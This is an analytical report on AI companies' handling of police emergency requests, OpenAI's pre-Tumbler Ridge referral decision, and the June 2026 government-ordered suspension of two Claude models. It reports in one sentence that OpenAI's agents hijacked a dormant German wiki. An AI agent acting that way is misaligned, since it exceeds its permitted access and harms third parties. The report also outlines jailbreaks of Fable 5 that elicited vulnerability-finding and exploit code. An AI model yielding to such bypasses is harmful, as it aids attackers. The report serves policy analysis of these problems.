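The rules differ most on whether an officer can get anything at all without legal process:

| Developer | How police send a request | When it discloses without legal process |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kodex portal only | Danger of death or serious physical injury, and the data is necessary to prevent it |
| Anthropic | Email | An emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death, and the data may avert it |
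| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) | Its own portal, with slower answers outside it | No emergency exception stated |

Anthropic's test is easier to meet than OpenAI's in that the harm need not be serious and the data only has to offer a chance of averting it. But its process is less suited to emergencies. Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests* lists 13 items for police to provide, five of them about the agency's location and none about the danger or how soon police need an answer. It gives no emergency phone number or response time. An officer can describe the emergency in the inquiry field, but Anthropic's staff would then have to notice it among the ordinary requests. If the user's account is through a business customer, Anthropic generally asks police to approach that business first, which could add the business's delay to Anthropic's own.

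SpaceXSI, which makes the chatbot Grok, wants every request signed by an authority with the power to issue compulsory orders. Its staff might still help a detective who has no such order, as the emergency exception allows, but a detective reading the company's rules would reasonably conclude that she needs a subpoena or a warrant first. The social network X, which belongs to the same group, accepts emergency requests, according to its *Guidelines for law enforcement*.

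Google and Meta had large teams responding to police data requests before they released chatbots, so an emergency request about a chatbot user can presumably go to staff who handle emergencies every day.

### Ten requests, one disclosure

OpenAI received one emergency request in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data in response. In the second half of 2025, it received ten and disclosed data for one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 requests for the first half of 2026 but no disclosure rate.

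| Half-year | Emergency requests | Data disclosed | Requests with legal process | Data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 53 |
| July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 | 299 | 208 |
| January–June 2026 | 28 | Not given | 766 | Not given |

One success in ten is far below Apple's 79%, and although the sample is tiny, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each request had independently had a 79% chance of success, the probability of at most one success in ten would be less than one in 100,000.

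OpenAI does not say why the nine requests failed. Some may not have involved danger to life, as Salgado said of some requests to Google, and others may have come from impostors. OpenAI's staff would have been right to refuse both kinds. In other cases, OpenAI may have found no matching account. Its requirement that the data be necessary could also have excluded cases that Apple would have accepted, in which case some people in real danger would have had to wait for a warrant.

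Anthropic has had even less practice. It received no government requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 22 requests backed by legal process and seven to preserve data, but no emergency requests. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in late July, did not yet include government requests for 2026.

### Staffing for one emergency a week

OpenAI received 28 requests in 181 days, or about one every six and a half days. Meta would receive 28 in under three hours, if the rough worldwide figure from Voronoi is right.

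OpenAI's load is small. It received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, including ordinary legal process as well as emergency requests. If each request took two hours, the work would come to about 61 hours a week, enough for two employees. Covering every hour of the week would take five, so OpenAI would probably put one employee on call.

A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of all hours, so if emergency requests arrive evenly, about 21 of the 28 came outside working hours. If five employees take turns being on call for a week, each can expect about one request per turn and, if OpenAI still grants only one in ten, would approve about one a year.

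These employees would have plenty of practice at finding and copying an account's data, which OpenAI did 208 times under legal process in the second half of 2025. They would have much less practice at deciding whether to accept an officer's word that someone may die. Emergency requests are so few that the detective is more likely to wait because the person on call is asleep, or is unsure and wants to ask a lawyer, than because other emergencies are ahead of hers.

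### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account over violent content. Employees reviewed the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026), OpenAI's threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company banned the account but did not contact the police because it found no credible or imminent planning.

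Some employees had wanted to alert police because the user had described gun violence over several days, which they took as a sign of real danger, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Mint. OpenAI's leaders decided against it. At a meeting that summer, staff discussed about ten cases to settle when the company should contact police. Investigators wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 that OpenAI typically made in a year, while the legal team wanted to give users more privacy.

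The cases were hard to tell apart. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since.

On 10 February 2026, the person behind the banned account, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and stepbrother, a teaching assistant and five students. The shooter then committed suicide.

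OpenAI did not have a police contact ready. On 11 February its staff had a meeting, arranged weeks earlier, with a provincial official about possibly opening an office in Canada. The next day they asked the province for an RCMP contact, and its director of policing put them in touch. The province said in a statement that OpenAI had not told anyone in government that it might hold evidence about the shootings, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). The RCMP confirmed that the company had approached it after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

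A standing channel would have removed this detour but saved very little time. The shooting came 225 to 254 days after the ban, depending on which day in June OpenAI banned the account. If OpenAI had decided to refer the account and then spent two days looking for the right officer, the search would have taken less than 1% of that period.

We do not know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the shooter from earlier mental health calls. A warning about guns might have led them to act or just to have another conversation.

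### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to them that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police and had loosened its referral criteria. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

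She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force before the shooting, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to review past flagged cases, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026).

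OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company now refers users to police. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The most serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured risk criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Brian Fishman, who heads its policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgment calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

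In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had failed to warn police and had not carried out the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants OpenAI to help pay for a new school and mental health care, according to the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

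### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter, or more than two a day. At that rate it would make over 800 in a year, at least 27 times the 15 to 30 that the Wall Street Journal reported.

The increase is probably real, because a looser threshold should produce more referrals, but its size is less certain. The lower figure comes from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's post gave no earlier quarter for comparison and no breakdown by place or outcome. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular report on this work in early 2027.

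If the figure is right, OpenAI now contacts police about 14 times as often as they send it an emergency request. Its staff therefore get regular practice at judging danger to life, though from users' conversations rather than an officer's form. The company also has to know whom to call in each place, and police need a way to confirm that an alarming message about a local teenager really comes from OpenAI.

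### How low should the threshold be?

Lower referral thresholds send police to the homes of people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has said that unannounced visits can distress a young person and their family. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist warns that a legal duty to report suspicious chats would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and would presumably spread to email and text messages. He wants companies to publish their referral standards and yearly numbers first.

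The Canadian government holds that companies should report credible warning signs quickly. After the February meeting, Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, expressed disappointment that OpenAI had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). Laura Huey, a sociologist, told Global News that police rely heavily on companies to act in the public interest, although those companies also want to protect their business. She suggested that clearer national rules may be needed.

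Geist's objection is strong against a law that forces companies to search private conversations, but it is a weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025, because employees had already read the chats. A referral would have required no extra surveillance and would have affected mainly one user's privacy.

A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff in lowering the threshold for referring users to police. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and 20 of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict threshold produces 30 referrals, including five of the 20 future attackers. A looser one produces 800, including 15 of them. Police therefore hear about ten more future attackers and 760 more people who were never going to attack anyone. If police stop one in five of the attackers referred to them, the looser threshold prevents two more attacks, with 380 additional needless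 referrals for each.

The right threshold for referrals depends partly on how police respond, which an AI company cannot control. Many people would accept 380 awkward conversations to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 380 armed raids. The threshold also depends on how many future attackers the extra referrals include, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let us estimate this.

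### Where the time went

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the delay came from OpenAI's judgment about whether to make a referral. The company had detected the account, read the chats and discussed a referral within the same month, and then decided not to send one.

AI companies can send reports quickly when the decision is simple, as it is with child sexual abuse material. American law requires them to report it, and nobody has to predict what a user will do next. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. At Anthropic, 84% of such reports came from software that matches uploaded files against known images.

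OpenAI took much longer to notify the Australian government of an incident linked to the company. The incident involved access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of it in August, one to three months later, and told the government on 10 September. That was 10 to 40 days after OpenAI became aware, depending on when in August it did.

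A message to a government takes minutes to send, and in British Columbia a single request to the province was enough to reach the right police. Most of those 10 to 40 days must have been spent on other work, presumably investigating the access and deciding what to report. Some investigation is sensible, since false alarms waste officials' time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, as a response desk sends an IP address before the contents of a mailbox.

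Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials had also chosen not to disclose that the company's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and that it would develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. Unless those criteria are as settled as a response desk's, having a named contact in every government would save OpenAI hours at most, and deciding whether to alert that contact could still take weeks.

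## The June 2026 order to suspend two Claude models, hour by hour

On Friday 12 June 2026, US officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw two AI models it had released three days earlier, and the models were offline by about ten that night. No other restriction request to an AI company seems to have a public timeline with so many exact times. Some of the times come from published notices and logs, and others only from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

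Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for cyber defence. The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

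### From Amazon's warning to the letter

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

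Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was.

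Amodei spoke to about half a dozen senior officials over three calls. He thought they had misunderstood the jailbreak. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw anything. According to a senior White House official, Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The two sides disagree about whether this was a request or an ultimatum. The White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that there was only the deadline. The known times are consistent with parts of both accounts. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30 p.m., but the government's letter did not arrive until 5:21 p.m., so officials had almost three more hours to keep asking.

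One official also told Axios that the talks had begun "early Friday". This is harder to reconcile with the officials' account to Cai and Haslett that they tried to reach Amodei only after the morning meeting, though they may have spoken to other Anthropic staff earlier.

### From the letter to the shutdown

The 5:21 p.m. time comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the letter to forbid the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

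At 8:50 p.m., Anthropic announced on its status page that it had suspended access. (The copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) is marked 12:50 a.m. Universal Time on 13 June.) But at 9:01 p.m., Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, could still use Fable 5 on Claude's website and in its coding tool.

Willison then ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. He published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 answered at 9:57:59 p.m., and the next attempt ended in an error at 9:59:00.

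His access therefore ended about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived and about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. Snap says it answers most emergency data requests within half an hour, so even the shorter interval was roughly nine times as long.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei | Unnamed person close to Anthropic, in Cai and Haslett |
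| About 1 p.m. | The government calls and sets a 90-minute deadline | Unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | Documented in Anthropic's statement |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | Documented in a copy by IsDown |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works for one user | Documented by Willison |
| 9:59 p.m. | The same user's API access ends | Documented in Willison's log |

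Willison's log is accurate to about a minute, but only for one account using one route. If Anthropic disconnected its customers in groups, others may have lost access earlier or later. Willison did not test Mythos 5, and he published no later check of the website. Axios reports that Fable 5 went offline by about 10 p.m., as do Herrera and Nolan. This supports his time, although the reporters could have taken it from his public log.

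Customers could also reach the models through cloud platforms and resellers, but the times for these are less exact. At 9:26 p.m., Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice kept by the outage tracker Pingoru (2026). The notice doesn't show when access ended. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant the same day but didn't give an hour. Netlify, which offers AI models to web developers, first reported failing requests at 4:25 the next morning, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify attributed the failures to Anthropic's suspension, so they had probably been happening for hours before it posted a notice. No hour seems to be public for Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

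The time of day also helped. The letter reached Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, at 2:21 p.m. local time on a Friday, when its lawyers and engineers were presumably at work. If the letter had arrived at three in the morning, Anthropic might have taken much longer to comply.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter applied only to foreign nationals, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a French engineer in Boston would still have had access.

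Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. A login check would have missed many of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build such models into their internal tools and automated agents. If 100 employees use Fable 5 through one company account, Anthropic may see a single American customer and not know any employee's citizenship.

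The government also seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

The Commerce Department used a fast legal tool, the "is informed" letter, which is a confidential written notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. No judge has to sign the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to.

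It is much less clear whether the tool was lawful here. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a user's prompt "releases" a model's technology, because the user never sees its code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, though the essay argues that this is hard to reconcile with existing rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown. Anthropic had complied within hours, so any legal defect in the order did not delay the shutdown.

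### What evidence did Anthropic have?

Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had also read a report that it believed had led to the order, and said other public models could do the same things.

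Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those principles. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask.

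The complaint about missing details is strongest for the 1 p.m. call. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about its finding, and Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was too specific to be as dangerous as a general one. So at some point that afternoon he must have known roughly what worried the officials, even if they had given him nothing in writing.

### The government's case

Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public because of their hacking abilities. Fable 5 was safe to sell only if its safeguards held, and Amazon had reported a way around them. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had the National Security Agency (NSA) look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". The US official who spoke to Axios said the government also ran its own tests.

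Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had jailbroken Fable 5 within a few hours of getting access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model at first gave malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task with software tools. The institute called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the British result was more worrying than a request to fix some code.

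Officials also thought Anthropic was not taking the problem seriously. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the company had put the "continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. An administration official told Axios that none of the rival models with the same weakness was as capable as Mythos.

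This is a good argument for a short pause, because on Friday afternoon nobody could be sure how far someone might take the bypass, and Anthropic could switch a model back on if the fear proved mistaken. The case for a 90-minute deadline is weaker. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. If the company's comparisons are right, hackers could also get the same help from other models all weekend. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and the government does not seem to have published its own tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the comparisons are right.

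The government and Anthropic also had little trust in each other. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. If so, officials had a head start on 12 June that they might not have with another company.

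### Which stage took longest?

The five-point clock from the case of the missing boy also works here, although two of the points have only a range.

| Point | 12 June | Time since the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision to ask | Friday morning, hour unknown | |
| 2. Arrival | About 1 p.m. | Unknown |
| 3. Verification | No reported doubt that the callers were genuine | Close to zero |
| 4. Company's decision | Between 5:21 p.m. and 8:50 p.m. | 4 hours 21 minutes to 7 hours 50 minutes |
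| 5. Effect | 9:59 p.m. for one API user | 1 hour 9 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes |

Anthropic did not agree to anything before the letter, and it had clearly decided by the time it posted the status notice. Its decision took longer than any other timed stage, unless it decided within about nine minutes of receiving the letter. That seems unlikely, because Amodei called Lutnick to discuss what the letter meant.

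Checking the callers' identity took almost no time because Amodei had been meeting senior officials since April, but judging their claim was much harder. A reviewer at a response desk can accept a detective's word that a boy is in danger, but Amodei disagreed with the officials about the jailbreak. Four hours of phone calls did not change his mind, and he complied only when he had a legal order.

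According to Axios, Amazon gave its warning on Thursday night, so at least 13 hours passed before the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday. Officials may have spent longer preparing the request than Anthropic spent disputing it and carrying it out, unless the talks began early on Friday.

An earlier request went more smoothly. A few weeks before, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one global telecommunications company from Mythos, and Anthropic did so quickly, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan, though no exact time is public. The request named a single customer, so Anthropic could comply without checking anyone's nationality or disconnecting anyone else.

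### Eighteen days to lift the order

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. According to the US official cited by Axios, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, said that Anthropic's first changes were not good enough.

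On 26 June Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. He exempted "certain trusted partners" and the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic from the licence requirement, but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the department could name the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, which it could not do for Fable 5, a product open to the public. The Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5, Axios' *Scoop* reported.

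Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on the evening of Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited somewhat longer. The order took 18 days to lift, more than 90 times as long as the 4 hours and 38 minutes from the letter to the shutdown.

Most of that time went into building and approving a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That is consistent with CAISI's earlier rejection, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one known technique.

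The publicly known parts of the fix did not address nationality, the stated subject of the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreigners. This fits the view that the nationality rule was mainly a way to get the models switched off.

Customers suffered much of the harm from the delay. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. When the model became unavailable, developers found that automated jobs had stopped partway through, and companies rushed to replace it with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

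### What Anthropic promised

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks 24 hours a day. It said it would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and notify the appropriate government officials. It also offered the government earlier access to its most capable new models, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests, and a chance to test new safeguards independently.

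With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. An example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

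A shared scale could have shortened the argument on 12 June, because Amodei and the officials disagreed mainly about how serious the bypass was. By Anthropic's account, the bypass would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. But the two sides would still have had to agree on the score, and Anthropic has not set a limit in hours for reaching that agreement or for notifying the government. The round-the-clock team will also watch for reports of jailbreaks, which is a different job from answering a government that wants a model withdrawn.

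Relations have since improved. In September Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and said the company had done what the government asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On Wednesday 24 June, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that officials wanted the model to go to a short list of trusted partners first, and would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

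OpenAI began the limited preview two days later. The timing of officials' first request does not seem to be public, so we cannot compare OpenAI's turnaround time with Anthropic's. OpenAI had a much easier task because it had not yet released the model. It did not have to disconnect users or ask cloud platforms to revoke access, and because the government was approving each customer, it did not have to work out who was a foreigner. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic after Amodei declined to withdraw a model voluntarily.

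OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. A restriction before launch can take effect almost at once, but would-be customers still have to wait for it to end. On 3 July, a week after the preview began and two days after Fable 5 returned, Axios still described GPT-5.6 as on hold, with OpenAI and the government in daily technical talks about its release.

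## Using such a channel to ask for a model to be restricted

Suppose that at nine in the evening an official at CAISI learns of a jailbreak spreading on a public forum. It seems to make a popular AI model write working attacks on hospital computers, and she wants the developer to stop this tonight. Her restriction request would pass through the same stages as the detective's request for the stranger's data, but most of the stages involve different work:

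| Stage | Emergency data request | Restriction request |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The emergency exception in section 2702 | No general one; it depends on the agency and the measure |
| Identity | An officer from one of about 18,000 police agencies | An official from one of a few national offices |
| Evidence | The officer's description of the danger | Prompts and answers that the company can reproduce |
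| Decision | A trained reviewer | A reviewer for one account, executives for a whole model |
| Execution | Copying one account's records | Cutting off the company's own products, cloud platforms and resellers |
| Confirmation | The detective opens the file | Somebody tests every route to the model |
| Reversal | Impossible once police have read the data | Possible, but sometimes slow |

### Who may ask, and under what law

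Section 2702 does not address restricting a service. The official can make her request, and the developer can agree to it, without relying on that section. A company can generally withdraw its own product, subject mainly to its contracts with customers.

But the law that protects companies when they disclose data does not cover a shutdown. If a hospital's scheduling software stops working because the model it runs on has been shut down, the developer cannot defend itself in a lawsuit by citing good-faith reliance on section 2702. In *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for restricting AI models after their release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggest addressing this in advance with a contract clause that allows such restrictions.

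If the developer refuses, the official needs someone who has the power to compel it. CAISI tests models but does not control exports, so she would have to persuade other officials in the Commerce Department to send the kind of letter that Anthropic received in June. Export controls would also be poorly suited to restricting a model offered only to Americans. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it sets no deadline in hours. The EU's one-hour removal rule covers only terrorist content.

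### OpenAI's separate route for restricting content

OpenAI's written rules for government requests to remove or restrict content differ from its rules for data requests. Officials must write from a government email address, explain the legal basis for the demand and identify the content. OpenAI then considers whether the content breaks its terms, whether the legal basis is valid and how the restriction would affect users' human rights. It decides whether and how much to restrict, and may tell users about the demand.

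These rules would work for a shared conversation that breaks a country's law. They would not help the CAISI official much, because she wants to restrict something the model can do and has no single piece of content to identify. The rules also have no emergency version, so an official must give a legal basis however urgent the case is, and OpenAI promises no response time.

The check on identity is weaker too. An official email address is enough, whereas data requests must go through the Kodex portal.

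Companies also face demands to limit what their models can do, according to *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), which recounts a discussion among technology companies, academics and rights groups. OpenAI may handle such demands through its executives and government relations staff, as it seems to have done with GPT-5.6, but its published policy does not describe that route.

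### Is the caller genuine, and is she right?

Checking the official's identity should be easier than checking a detective's, because only a few offices are likely to ask for a restriction on a whole model. The developer can keep a list of their phone numbers and call back within 5 to 15 minutes. Forgery is still a risk, because a competitor or blackmailer could profit from an outage. But customers notice at once when a model disappears, whereas the victim of a forged data request may never find out. A forged order took Kodex offline in 2025 for less than four hours.

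The technical evidence is harder to check. A reviewer can understand from a paragraph why a missing boy may be in danger, but a paragraph about a jailbreak proves very little. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter blocks only as a precaution, because the request is probably harmless.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

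A screenshot of the model answering a question about hacking could come from any of the three. The official would do better to send the exact prompts, the full answers, the number of attempts it took, and the results of the same prompts on weaker models. If the weaker models can write the same attacks, restricting this one will not protect the hospitals.

With working prompts, the developer's engineers could probably reproduce the answers within an hour. Finding out how far an attacker could take the method is much slower, and took Britain's AI Security Institute two more days with Fable 5. So the developer will have to decide that evening on incomplete evidence.

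The government may not have enough people to prepare such evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) warned that the United States had too few AI security specialists for a national security crisis, and that hiring more of them typically took months. The NSA and CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, so some capacity exists, but nobody has shown that it is available outside working hours.

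### Who can decide at night?

A reviewer who releases one account's records follows an existing policy, but an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to have the authority to withdraw a company's main product. On 12 June, officials took up to 75 minutes just to get Anthropic's chief executive on the phone.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write down in advance who can order each restriction and who takes over if that person is unavailable. They suggest giving the work to a security operations centre, a team that usually works day and night. An analyst could alert the centre's director, who would alert the company's head of security. They leave each developer to decide how to divide this authority, but cite Toyota's "Andon cord", which any production-line worker can pull to stop the line. Amazon gives customer service staff a similar power to withdraw a product from sale after reports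 of defects.

An Andon cord, which would let any employee restrict a model, would avoid the wait for a chief executive but give an impostor more people to deceive. A sensible compromise would be to let whoever is on call suspend an account or tighten a filter, but require two senior people to approve restricting a whole model.

### Reaching every copy

A developer can cut off its own website, apps and API directly, but one user still had access to Fable 5 for 69 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension. Cloud platforms and resellers then have to act or pass on the change, and their customers may not know that their own software uses the model.

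Some of these customers could suffer serious harm, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on a fallback with them beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Developers could also cut off everyone except a list of approved users, but this is not always safe. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company rejects the idea because attackers could break into the approved accounts and carry on from there.

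A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for such models. A cloud company could still shut down rented servers that run a dangerous copy, but not a computer in somebody's office. If the model the CAISI official wants restricted has been published this way, a fast channel to its developer will be of little use.

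To confirm a restriction, the official would have to show that nobody can reach the model, which is harder than checking that a file has arrived. Willison's script for Fable 5 is a good start, but the official would need a similar test for the website, the API, each cloud platform and the main resellers, using ordinary accounts in several countries.

Lifting a restriction also takes planning, as Fable 5's 18-day absence showed. A mistaken shutdown would be much shorter if the request named the test the developer must pass and set a date when the restriction expires unless renewed.

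### Four sizes of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues list five ways to restrict a model: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use it, limiting its abilities, limiting what people may use it for, and shutting it down completely. For an urgent request, sorting these by how many people they affect is more useful.

| Size | Example | Who is affected | Known times |
|---|---|---|---|
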